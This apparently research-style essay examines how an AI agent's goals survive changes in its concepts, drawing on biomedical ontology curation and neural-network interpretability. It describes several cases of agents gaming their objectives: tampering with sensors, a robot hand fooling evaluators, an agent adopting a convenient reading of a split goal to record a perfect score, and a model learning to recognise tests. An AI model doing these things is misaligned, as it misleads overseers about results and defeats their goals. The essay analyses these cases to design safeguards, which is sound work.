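In one example, a channel takes in a message of a million random bits and puts out a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy. Another is almost certain that the channel is broken and the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion. For the agent that expects a copy, the message is a natural latent, because it can be read at either end. For the other agent, the input and output share no information, so its natural latent is empty. The two latents differ by a million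 bits, although the divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits.

Fifty bits is not much evidence. If the channel is broken, each output bit matches the input half the time, so 50 matches in a row have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. Seeing them would bring the doubtful agent to even odds.

A small amount of evidence can also split a concept that a goal depends on. Suppose an agent believes that the channel works, and its designers have asked it to protect "the message". It then learns that the channel is broken. Its new model contains two unrelated strings of bits where the old one had a single message, and the goal doesn't determine which of them to protect.

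A commenter on the post questioned whether this is a defect, since one well-designed experiment can decide between two theories of how the brain works, and researchers who read about it should then change their concepts a lot. This seems right, but it also means that an agent can't infer from a small change in its predictions that its goal will carry over. The post describes a partial remedy, a noisier kind of latent variable. With it, the two agents in the channel example agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the variable implies about the messages. The post also proves a general bound for this construction but calls the bound mediocre, because it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

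### Goals as weighted features

An agent can also avoid working out the map if it can relearn its old goal in its new concepts. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) study this for AI systems that learn people's goals from their feedback. They describe a person's concepts as a list of features, and λ(ξ) lists the degree to which a possible course of events ξ has each feature. The person's goal is a list of weights R, one for each feature, and the value of ξ is the weighted sum λ(ξ) · R.

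Suppose the AI describes the same events with different features, λ̂(ξ). A linear translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the AI's features into the person's, so that λ(ξ) = Ψλ̂(ξ) for every ξ. The person's weights become R̂ = ΨᵀR in the AI's features, and every course of events keeps its value. For example, if the person's feature "breast pain in one breast" is the sum of the AI's features for the left and right sides, a weight of −1 on that feature becomes a weight of −1 on each of the AI's two features.

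Nobody has to find Ψ. If it exists, some set of weights on the AI's own features expresses the person's goal exactly, and the AI can try to learn those weights from feedback. Lang and Forré illustrate the learning step with a child who rates four stories. The numbers show how strongly each story has each feature:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
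|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

These are four equations with four unknown weights, and the only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Without the third story, the weight on scariness could be anything. Outside knowledge could replace the missing rating. For example, if the AI knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, it could infer from the other three stories that the weight on scariness is 1.

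More feedback doesn't always help. In another of their examples, a person rates samples of computer code and misses a security flaw in one of them. No other sample has such a flaw, so the ratings fit a goal that rewards security flaws as well as they fit one that penalises them. The ambiguity disappears if the AI also gets a rating for code in which the person does spot a flaw.

The AI also has to know what the person believed at the time. In a 2017 experiment that Lang and Forré cite, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but appeared to have grasped it, and the evaluators approved. An AI that links their approval to what happened will learn to hover in front of the ball, while one that links it to what they thought had happened will learn to grasp it. Lang and Forré therefore require the translation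 to be "belief-compatible", which means that Ψ must also turn the AI's description of the person's beliefs into the person's own.

This second condition is relevant to any agent that revises its model after receiving its instructions. For instance, the designers believed that bacteria had no cytoskeleton when they forbade drugs that attack it. Neither De Blanc's method nor the theorem about natural latents accounts for such a belief.

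Lang and Forré's guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The translation has to be exact, and they leave an approximate theory to future work. The goal must also be a weighted sum of features, which can't express a preference for scary stories only when they end happily, unless that combination is itself a feature. They suggest that large AI models could supply the features and simulate the person's beliefs, but they haven't tested this. They call simulating beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal.

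### Could an agent keep its original concepts forever?

A sceptic might say that a well-designed agent doesn't need to translate its goal. Such an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. If the prior is rich enough, some hypothesis stated in the original concepts will fit whatever the agent observes. The agent then shifts probability between hypotheses without ever replacing its model, and its utility function applies to every hypothesis. On this view, only agents built to switch models face ontological crises.

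The sceptic is right that such an agent's goal would always be well defined, but the goal could still lose its connection to what the designers wanted. Arbital's AIXI-atomic, an agent of this kind, ended up pursuing diamonds in an imaginary universe. This is arguably worse than a crisis, because an undefined goal can at least trigger an error. A less expressive prior would not help, since the agent would become more and more confused by evidence that none of its hypotheses could explain.

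The sceptic could ask for a better prior instead, but it would work only for discoveries that the designers had allowed for. Its hypotheses might describe diamond in terms of chemistry and leave open what atoms are made of, so that the agent could discover nuclei without changing the concept in its goal. To allow for such a discovery, the designers would need to state how each possible kind of underlying matter could form carbon atoms, which means writing the translation in advance. De Blanc's plan to translate the utility function into every model before the agent starts is similar and has the same limitation.

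### Goals defined on sensor readings

A goal about sensor readings also seems to need no translation, but it gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors, as in the thermometer example.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining the goal on the agent's learned model of its environment, which the agent builds from both its actions and its observations. The actions matter because an agent that remembers lighting a match under the thermometer can infer that the room is still cold, so the reading of 20 °C doesn't satisfy its goal. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares such an agent to a dog owner who cares about the dogs' well-being. The owner has a reason to avoid delusions, because a false belief that the dogs are well doesn't help the dogs.

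In this approach, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is an average over the hidden events z that could lie behind it:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) · u(h, z)

The formula shows that goals about sensors and goals about the world are less distinct than they seem. The left-hand side depends only on the agent's actions and observations, but the agent needs a model of what caused those observations to calculate it.

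This brings back the need for a translation. The designers write the goal before the agent has learned its model, so they can only give the agent a specification to match against whatever it finds. *Model-based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the specification may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. A specification of carbon as a basic kind of object would match nothing in a model with nuclei. Matching does have one advantage over translating from each model to the next. Homer's AI carried an early mistake into later versions, but an agent that returns to the original specification whenever it updates its model would not.

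Sensory goals would be stable only while the sensors stayed the same, even if we restricted such goals to agents that are too limited to tamper with their sensors, such as an ordinary thermostat. De Blanc assumes that the sensors never change and lists their replacement among the problems his method doesn't solve. If engineers give an agent a new camera, a goal defined on the old camera's images needs a translation too.

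### Evidence and purpose

These methods compare what models contain and predict, or learn from people's ratings. Curators also look at the evidence behind a record and the reason somebody wanted a term. A map like de Blanc's might have split "methylated histone binding" between readers and erasers, as it split the middle of the corridor, but the curators could check the publications. They could not have learned whether "eukaryotic" expressed a belief or a requirement by comparing the two definitions of the cytoskeleton.

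An agent could use evidence and purpose as well, if its designers recorded them. Given a note that the charging socket was at the second place in the corridor, it could look for the socket and ignore the map. The note would be useful even if the new model had a hundred places or wasn't a corridor.

Calculation has an advantage when there are too many links for people to check, as with the *Andropogon* grasses. A program could compare two large world models and list the concepts whose translation is doubtful. It could also multiply successive maps, much as SNOMED International combines its links, although each step may spread a goal over more states.

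In de Blanc's corridor, such a program would flag the middle place, which the map splits between two old places, but not place 2, which the map matches to the old second place with a probability of 1. If the designers had wanted the agent to be two steps from the right end, that match would be wrong, and they would find the error only by checking the translation of every concept in the goal, including those the program did not flag.

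## Who decides what the old goal means in the new terms?

A program can list doubtful translations, but somebody has to accept or reject each one. The curators who edit a term in a biomedical ontology are often not the people whose records depend on it, so the projects have rules for consulting those users. An agent that revises its own world model has nobody to consult unless its designers provide someone.

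### How curators announce and discuss a change

The OBO Foundry requires every ontology to name one person who is responsible for it. Under its *Locus of Authority (principle 11)*, this person mediates discussions about how to maintain the ontology as science advances and makes sure that all user feedback gets a response. A mailing list or help desk doesn't qualify, because each member of a group may leave the reply to someone else. The principle makes this person responsible for the discussion but doesn't specify how to settle disputes.

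Users also need to hear about a change while they can still influence it. The OBO Foundry's *Notification of Changes (principle 13)* asks curators to announce planned retirements and large rearrangements at least seven days before the release, with a link to a place for discussion. Release notes published with the change don't count as notice. Mondo's waiting period is at least two months, and according to its *FAQs*, users can ask the curators during that time to keep a term.

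Silence usually counts as agreement. The standard notice in the Gene Ontology's guide for editors includes a deadline and the statement that "we will assume that you agree" unless someone objects by then. The Ontology Development Kit, a set of tools and guides for editors, suggests seven days, or longer if the change requires a lot of reannotation. If a small database's only curator is away that week, the database is counted as agreeing to a change the curator hasn't seen. It can keep using the old release, because the OBO Foundry's *Versioning (principle 4)* forbids any change to a file after its release, even to fix a mistake.

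The OBO Foundry revises its own principles in a similar way. Its editorial group posts a proposed revision as a public ticket and has two weeks to comment on it. A separate operations committee must then approve the wording.

All this consultation takes time, and people may stop reading notices if they get too many. At the Gene Ontology's *Ontology meeting 2022-11-28* (2022), the editors questioned whether every announcement was necessary and whether they were spamming people.

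### A disputed pathway

One dispute, in a public Gene Ontology ticket titled *Obsoletion request*, was over a curator's proposal to retire "stress-activated protein kinase signaling cascade", "stress-activated MAPK cascade" and the terms for their regulation. MAPK cascades are chains of enzymes that carry signals through a cell, each enzyme activating the next by attaching a phosphate group. The curator argued that these terms were really the names of proteins, and that most or all of those proteins responded to other stimuli as well as stress.

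The notice listed the affected databases and their share of the 159 annotations, from one at dictyBase to 57 at UniProt. Databases that accepted the automatic replacement didn't have to do anything.

The curator received an objection by email and copied the exchange onto the public ticket. In the reply, the curator offered to keep the terms if somebody could describe the pathway accurately and explain how it differed from MAPK cascades in general, and pointed to the term "p38MAPK cascade" as a model. The Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Gene Ontology Term* entry for that term names the enzymes involved and lists several signals, including stress and growth factors. By contrast, *stress-activated MAPK cascade*, an entry in the zebrafish database ZFIN, gives an almost circular definition of the cascade as one that begins when a stress-activated MAP kinase cascade becomes active.

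The old term was also ambiguous. The curator noticed that it often seemed to mean the JNK cascade, which has its own term, while ZFIN lists "p38 cascade" as a synonym.

The discussion led to a compromise about a third term, "response to stress". The Gene Ontology had marked it as too general for annotation, but the participants agreed that it was sometimes the right description of what a protein was doing. The curator removed the mark so that annotators could name a precise cascade and add, as extra detail, that it was part of a response to stress.

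ZFIN's undated entry doesn't label the disputed term obsolete, which could mean that the curators kept the term or that ZFIN's copy predates its retirement. Other proposals to retire terms have certainly lapsed. The Monarch Initiative's *monarch-initiative/mondo* (2023), the notes for Mondo's December 2023 release, reports 484 retired terms and six terms that were no longer candidates for retirement.

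The curator gave a reason that others could check, named the groups that the change would burden, and stated what would justify keeping the terms. Designers could require the same of any proposal to translate an agent's goal.

### Describing a change so that people can judge it

Users can't object to a change they don't understand. *A change language for ontologies and knowledge graphs* (2025) reports on a survey of people who build and use biomedical ontologies, conducted around a virtual workshop in 2023. Of the respondents, 82% considered it very important to understand changes in the ontologies they used, but only 8% were satisfied with the ways of viewing those changes. 17% were very or extremely satisfied with how long their own requests took. The paper doesn't give the number of respondents, and they probably care about the subject more than most.

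The usual tools are part of the trouble because they compare two releases one logical statement at a time. If a curator moves a term to a new parent, the tool lists a deletion and an insertion, and the reader has to work out that they belong together. The survey's respondents wanted descriptions closer to the way they think about changes.

The paper therefore proposes the Knowledge Graph Change Language, or KGCL, which expresses each edit as a short command in restricted English, such as "move 'Parkinson disease' under 'neurodegenerative disease'". Curators can use the same command to request an edit or to describe one they have made. A program called Ontobot looks for these commands in public tickets and prepares the edits. In Mondo, an edit takes effect only after at least one curator has approved it. The developers have also drafted a "provisional" setting that stores a proposed change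 in the ontology, where users can see it, without applying it.

KGCL didn't yet cover merges and splits, the revisions that cause the most trouble for old records. It also describes edits to a term, not changes in its meaning. One of the paper's examples renames a term from "wax" to "oil". If the term had always stood for oil, the command would correct a bad label. If it had stood for wax, every old record about wax would now appear to be about oil. The command is the same in both cases, so the curator who approves it has to know which case applies.

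### How much of this work AI does

Language models can already draft many of these edits. Aleksander and colleagues report on an evaluation of models that write new terms for the Gene Ontology and several other ontologies. The models produced some definitions that were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The report doesn't give an error rate. The result suggests that requiring one curator's approval protects an ontology much better when that curator is a specialist.

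The agent that now helps the Gene Ontology's curators is based on more capable models. It researches and creates terms and checks its edits with ROBOT. Such a tool can detect a reference to a retired term, but it can miss a subtly wrong definition that is well formed.

The copy of the agent's instructions at SkillsMP indicates which mistakes its developers were worried about. The agent must look up identifiers from other ontologies, never guess them. When it reviews an annotation to a term due for retirement, it can recommend a more specific term, a broader one, or removal, but it must quote the passage in the publication that supports its recommendation.

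The instructions give an example of splitting an ambiguous term, "leg development", whose definition describes a leg as an appendage on which an organism walks. The agent replaces it with "limb development", for vertebrates whose limbs evolved from fins, and "insect leg development". The agent also has to reassign the synonyms. "Appendage development" was an exact synonym of the old term but is only loosely related to "limb development", because insects have appendages too.

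Other projects also have AI contributors. In November 2025, GitHub's Copilot agent drafted ten drug response terms and requested a human curator's review, as GitHub's *Add 10 drug response terms for GWAS catalog phenotypes* (2025) records. The Monarch Initiative's *monarch-initiative/mondo* (2025), Mondo's December release, credits a "Dragon-AI Agent" as a contributor.

KGCL's developers are using old tickets and the edits that followed them to build a test for such agents. The test can measure how often an agent makes the same edit as the curators. A high score wouldn't show that its edits were right, since curators sometimes reverse their own decisions.

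Aleksander and colleagues are more cautious about letting AI draw conclusions about genes. They recommend established statistical methods over language models for analysing gene lists, because the models' interpretations are hard to evaluate. As of December 2025, the Gene Ontology also excluded functions that the newest AI tools predict from protein sequences. A recent competition for such tools had a record number of entrants, but their predictions weren't precise enough.

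Some developers now also use the ontology to train AI models. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative trained rBio, a language model that answers questions about cell biology, partly by rewarding it for agreeing with the Gene Ontology. If a curator revises a term, a later version of such a model could therefore learn to give different answers.

### Curator and user at once

As long as separate people maintain the ontology, a model like rBio can earn this reward only by giving answers that fit the ontology. If the model could also edit the ontology, it could widen a term's definition until the model's wrong answers counted as right.

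Curators have little to gain from a convenient reading of a term, because nobody judges them by whether a particular drug blocks a particular cascade. They do have some stake, since retiring a term leaves one fewer to maintain, and an automatic replacement could save somebody from reviewing 159 annotations. But users who lose by a change can complain.

An agent's success can depend directly on how it translates its goal. Suppose its designers ask for a drug that blocks the "stress-activated MAPK cascade" as fully as possible, and the agent learns that this could mean the JNK cascade or the p38 cascade. It can choose from three drugs. The evidence about what the designers meant favours p38 by 70% to 30%. The numbers are invented.

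| Drug | JNK cascade blocked | p38 cascade blocked | Expected result for the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 30% |
| B | 0% | 60% | 42% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If the agent adopts whichever reading lets it score highest, it will decide that the goal was about JNK, choose drug A and record a perfect result. The designers would expect more from drug B, and the agent's choice will probably not help them at all.

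A competent agent has no reason to cheat itself in this way while its old goal still applies to the outcomes it is considering. An agent that wants diamonds won't redefine "diamond" as "glass", because it can foresee that it would then make fewer diamonds. But once the concept has split, the old goal no longer ranks drug A against drug B, so it gives the agent no reason to reject the easier reading. The agent may therefore be most open to a convenient translation when it needs a new one.

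If an agent's developers train it on its own reports of success, they will reinforce whatever ways of translating the old goal produce good reports, even if the agent has no motive to cheat.

The designers could require the agent to settle the translation before it calculates how well it could do under each reading. This would be hard to enforce in a single system that already knows a lot about drugs. It would be safer to let the agent propose a translation but leave approval to someone else, as with Ontobot's edits. The agent shouldn't be able to change the approval rule by itself. Nor should it treat silence as agreement, because it could then get a translation approved by asking when nobody was available.

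### Asking when a concept splits

Stuart Armstrong proposes that an agent should become cautious, and ask people for guidance, when the concepts in its goal split. His test compares the possible translations of the goal with the situations in which people first defined it. Let R be the old goal and q a function that turns a situation in the new model back into an old one by dropping the new details. A new goal R* is then a translation of R if

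R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new situation e that corresponds to an old one. If several translations pass this test but disagree about other situations, the goal has split.

Taken literally, the test would find a split almost everywhere, because even "Block the cascade, except in patients treated after next Tuesday" agrees with the original goal in every past case. Armstrong therefore counts only translations that are simple to state, but he leaves open how simple they must be and how much disagreement matters. If the designers set these limits too strictly, the agent will miss real splits, but if they set them too loosely, it will ask its supervisors so many questions that they stop paying attention, as the Gene Ontology's editors feared would happen with their notices.

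When the agent does find a split, it can look for an action that is acceptable under every reading. One rule Armstrong discusses is to choose the action with the best worst case. In the table, that action is drug C, which blocks 40% of either cascade, while drugs A and B could each achieve nothing. The rule protects the designers from a wrong guess but can lead to overly cautious choices. If one reading makes every drug useless, all the worst cases are equally bad and the rule gives no guidance.

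Asking is often better. If the designers answer "JNK", the agent can use drug A and block the cascade completely. If they answer "p38", it can use drug B and block 60%. Before it asks, the expected result is therefore

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 60% = 72%

compared with 42% for the best drug it could choose without asking. The difference of 30 percentage points is the most that an answer could be worth.

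This calculation assumes that the agent has noticed both readings. No measure of uncertainty is likely to catch every split, and Armstrong treats detection as a matter of degree. People's concepts can also split, as "honour" did, without any change in the agent's model. The agent would then have to learn of the split from them, so people need to notify the agent of splits, just as the agent needs to notify them.

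### Can people give the answer?

People may not understand the question, because an agent with a better model of the cell than any biologist could ask about a distinction nobody has a word for. The designers can often avoid this problem by judging consequences instead of concepts. In the CoinRun experiment, a person chose between two goals by looking at pictures, without knowing how the program represented a coin. The agent could likewise describe which patients each drug would help.

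But an agent that prefers one answer could choose pictures or patients that favour it. The curators missed the subtly wrong definitions even though the models that wrote them had, as far as anyone reported, no stake in the outcome. It would therefore be safer for a person or a separate program to choose the examples.

Armstrong also suggests a way to test whether people have understood an agent's concepts. Suppose they believe that an image classifier recognises pandas by white hair on the body and black hair on the arms. They give it examples with and without this pattern, which it uses for comparison but not for training. If it later classifies a gibbon as a panda although the pattern is missing, it reports that their interpretation has failed. The report doesn't explain the classifier's real concept, but people learn from it not to rely on their own account of that concept when they answer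 the next question.

People who understand the question may still disagree about the answer. Curators can often accommodate both sides, as they did when they made "response to stress" available alongside the more precise cascades. An agent that must give a patient one drug can't do this. It can look for an option that everyone accepts, but if there isn't one, the designers need to have decided in advance whose answer counts. A named contact like the one the OBO Foundry requires would at least ensure that the agent's question reached somebody.

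The disagreement may also involve people nobody asked. The notice about the MAPK terms went to databases with professional staff who could follow a public ticket. Patients who would take the drug have no such channel, so their silence is even weaker evidence of consent than silence from a curator on holiday.

The hardest objection is that the old goal may never have had a settled meaning. Armstrong accepts this for some concepts. He distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't fully stated from preferences that are undefined. Asking people more questions can resolve the first kind. With the second, people may give an answer, but it will be a new decision rather than a report of what they already wanted. For example, people now associate happiness with health, friends, a sense of identity and continuous experience, and they have never had to decide whether a being without the last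 two could be happy.

Some answers are still clearly wrong. A statue of a happy person isn't happy on any reasonable reading, so an agent can rule out a world full of statues without settling the less clear cases. In those cases, it should record people's answer as a decision, with the date and the names of those who made it, so that others can reconsider it later. Recording the answer as a discovery about what "happiness" had always meant would give later users less reason to question it.

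Armstrong also suggests that the agent avoid distant situations in which its goal becomes ambiguous. An agent with the goal of making people happier could treat illnesses and help people find friends for a long time before it had to decide about beings with no sense of identity. It would have to give up some opportunities, including any that people would have welcomed after thinking them through. But people would have time to do that thinking before the agent filled the world with such beings.

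## Can these practices be applied to the concepts of a trained neural network?

A curator who wants to revise a term can look it up, but a trained neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, has no list of its concepts. It consists of billions of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Nobody gives its concepts identifiers or records when they change. Arbital called this difficulty unknown representation, and it exists before any concept is revised.

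One objection is that such a network never revises its concepts at all. In most designs, the number of layers and the number of values in each layer stay the same, and training changes only the parameters. Formally, no term is ever added or split. But a change in parameters can have the same effect as a curator's edit. Suppose a certain pattern of activity appears inside a network whenever it reads about heart attacks. After more training, three things could be different:

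- Other texts may produce the pattern, so the concept covers more or less than before.
- The same texts may produce a different pattern, as if the concept had a new code.
- The pattern may have a different effect on what the network does next.

Not every mistake is a sign of such a change. A network trained only on black cats and white dogs may classify animals by colour and label the first white cat a dog. This mistake shows that its concept was wrong from the start, not that the concept has changed.

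### Sparse autoencoders

To notice a revision, researchers need units they can compare. Single neurons are poor units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the first network's activity into simpler parts called features.

At a chosen layer, the activity for each word or piece of a word is a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder calculates a strength zᵢ for each of its features and uses the strengths to rebuild h:

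h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, the pattern of activity the feature contributes, and c is a constant. There are usually many more features than numbers in h, but only a few, perhaps 64 of 16,384, may be active at once. Training makes the rebuilt activity as close to the original as this limit allows. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which should activate features for tennis, each player, a championship match and an event in England.

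The set of features is called a dictionary, and its entries are a little like ontology terms. Each has a direction, a set of texts that activate it, and a label, which a language model can write after reading those texts. Each also has a number, but this is only its position in the list. If the researchers train the autoencoder again, the same feature will have a different number, if it appears at all.

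### Do the same features come back?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features had similar enough directions both for detecting the feature and for rebuilding the model's activity. 42% of the features were shared. With 131,000 features on the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

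Running the method more times only slowly reduced the share of features found in a single dictionary. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear labels, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but not a complete list of what the network "truly" uses.

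A larger experiment was more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. The two studies used different models and layers, and Gerasimov and colleagues counted matches more loosely, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

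Removing the unstable features damaged the network's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features were also active less often and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Taken together, though, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of possible activity as those of another, so as a group they captured something real about the network, even though the individual features were arbitrary.

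Gerasimov and colleagues also ran the method on an untrained GPT-2 with random parameters. Few of its features were stable, yet automatic labels could still score well on them. A high-scoring label is therefore poor evidence that a feature corresponds to a concept in the network.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee stable features either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). A dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it captured 83% of the variation in the network's activity, compared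 with 89% for their main type.

Two dictionaries for the same network are like two classifications of the same grasses, where an expert has to record how each group in one relates to the groups in the other. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) expresses these relations as percentages. In two dictionaries for a tiny language model, feature 21 of one and feature 13 of the other both respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". The paper's method matches almost 99% of feature 21's activity to feature 13, but that accounts for only 55% of feature 13's activity. A taxonomist would say that feature 21 is roughly included in feature 13.

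The answer also depends on whether researchers compare the features' directions or the texts on which the features are active. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two features can have the same direction and never be active on the same text. Features that are always active together can also have unrelated directions. Two features matched by direction alone could therefore apply to entirely different things, just as two SNOMED CT codes with similar names can.

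### Features that split

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. Peng and colleagues studied this in embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can compare it with other texts. The table shows how often features for word beginnings were active on examples with each beginning.

| Dictionary size | Feature | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
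|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the larger dictionary, narrow features activate in most of the cases that the broad one used to cover. Someone who used the "a" feature to find words beginning with "a" would now miss about three quarters of those beginning with "ab". The Gene Ontology avoids this because an annotation to a narrow term also counts for its parents. An autoencoder has no such rule, and since it can activate only a few features at a time, it saves one by leaving the parent out.

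The broad feature came back in even larger dictionaries. When Peng and colleagues let the small dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest one, the temporary loss no longer occurred. The network had not changed, so this split came from the researchers' settings. An ontology's curators would see it as a reorganisation rather than a discovery.

Their other results also suggest that features are more durable than many researchers had thought. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. In a test with biological species, the two largest dictionaries best recovered both the broad groups and the narrow ones. But about 30% of the features in the dictionary of 4,096 lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary, and Peng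 and colleagues studied only two models, neither of which holds conversations or acts as an agent.

Some splits correct an ambiguity. One feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary was active both on mathematical transforms and on questions about the Transformers films and toys. The largest dictionary had separate features for the two. A record that a text activated the old feature would be ambiguous, like a record of "polycystic ovaries", but anyone who has kept the text can resolve the ambiguity by running it through the largest dictionary.

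Another approach divides up the network's parameters instead of its activity. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), only 2.7% of the components in a small version had more than one match in a version eight times as large, which suggests little splitting. But components generally matched poorly between sizes, so there may have been few matches to count.

### Following a feature through training

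To follow changes in the network itself, rather than only in the dictionary, researchers use a crosscoder, an autoencoder trained on several versions of the network at once. For a given text, each feature has one strength across all versions but a separate direction in each. If a version lacks the feature, its direction there shrinks towards zero.

A crosscoder therefore gives a feature something like a permanent identifier. Because the feature's strength is shared across versions, one feature can't easily stand for different things in different versions, a constraint much like the OBO Foundry's rule. If the network starts to use an old direction for new texts, the crosscoder should represent this as one feature fading and another appearing.

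*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied crosscoders to 32 snapshots of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. They usually lasted through more than 60% of the snapshots, but their directions kept changing. The directions before step 1,000 were almost unrelated to those after it, and later changes were slower. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) likewise found that directions drift long after a feature's meaning has formed and settle only late in training.

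In a network, the direction that represents a concept can change during training while the concept stays the same. The opposite happened to "Number of previous abortions" in SNOMED CT, which kept its code while its meaning changed. If designers had tied an agent's goal to a direction they found early in training, the goal could have stopped matching the concept they had in mind, even though that concept hadn't changed.

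Features can also gain and lose importance. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) measured how much each feature helped three models, each with about a billion parameters, match verbs to their subjects. In Pythia, a feature for the letters "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens, hardly at all after 4 billion, and again after 286 billion. Features for single words or languages tended to give way to more general ones. The measure covers only one grammatical skill, so a feature that seems to vanish may still help with other tasks.

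### Comparing a model with its successor

Developers would most like a list of what changed between one model and the next. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compare finding these changes to version control, the software that shows programmers which lines of code have changed. They report that Anthropic has already used such comparisons to track how one of its Claude models learned during training to recognise tests.

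The list can be badly wrong, however. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the basic version of Gemma 2 2B with the version trained for conversation. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the conversational version, but most of them were in the basic version too. In some cases the crosscoder had shrunk a weak direction to zero, and in others it had represented the same thing in the basic version with different features. A change log based on this method would have wrongly listed thousands of concepts as new.

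A different training method removed most of these errors. The remaining features included some for false information and several for refusing requests. Both kinds are plausible in a model that has learned to talk to the public.

Crosscoders can also make the opposite error, treating a feature as shared when only one model has it, because their training favors shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models could use. In a comparison of Llama with the Chinese model Qwen, this produced a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama feature for claims of American superiority. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed Qwen's answers on sensitive topics accordingly. In tests with known answers, the method found more of the real differences but also raised more false alarms. Jiralerspong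 and Bricken prefer that balance for safety checks, and it would also suit an agent's designers if they had time to examine the alarms. However, Llama and Qwen come from different companies, and a direct successor may differ from its predecessor in subtler ways.

Researchers can avoid matching by keeping the old dictionary, much like staying with an old release of an ontology. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a method that runs every later version of a model through one fixed dictionary and measures the change in each feature's average strength. *From Weights to Features* (2026) also uses a frozen dictionary, as coordinates for limiting how far a model's features drift while it learns new tasks. Keeping the dictionary fixed makes measurements comparable across versions, but a concept that only the new model has will be missing or will show up as a mixture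 of old ones.

### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

If networks tend to develop the same concepts, a goal stated in one network's concepts is more likely to carry over to the next. Wentworth and Lorell offer natural latents as a partial explanation of why networks might converge in this way. They say that convergence is largely the default in practice, citing a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues and the success of merging parts of separately trained networks.

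*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Marcus Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct test. In many language models, researchers can find a direction that makes the model refuse a request when added to its activity. The study translated this direction between 110 pairs of models from five families, using a linear map, which is a fixed table of weights. With a map based on ordinary questions, the translated direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own direction. When the map was also based on unlabelled prompts of the kind that models refuse, the figure rose to 102%. Control directions achieved at most 1%.

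This is strong evidence that the models represent refusal in corresponding ways. But the translation map worked well only where it had examples. Earlier researchers had reported that maps between models fail when the subject changes, and the study attributes those failures to a lack of examples too. An agent's designers would need examples from the situations in which its goal will matter, and they may not have seen those situations yet.

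Today's language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so their agreement may not extend to a system that learns in another way. Models can also share a space of possible activity without dividing it into the same features, as the repeated runs on GPT-2 show for a single network. When Jiralerspong and Bricken used a linear map to transfer features between Llama and Qwen, many of those in the reserved parts had no similar effect in the other model. Differences like the political features would matter to a goal about fairness or truth.

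### Goals in writing

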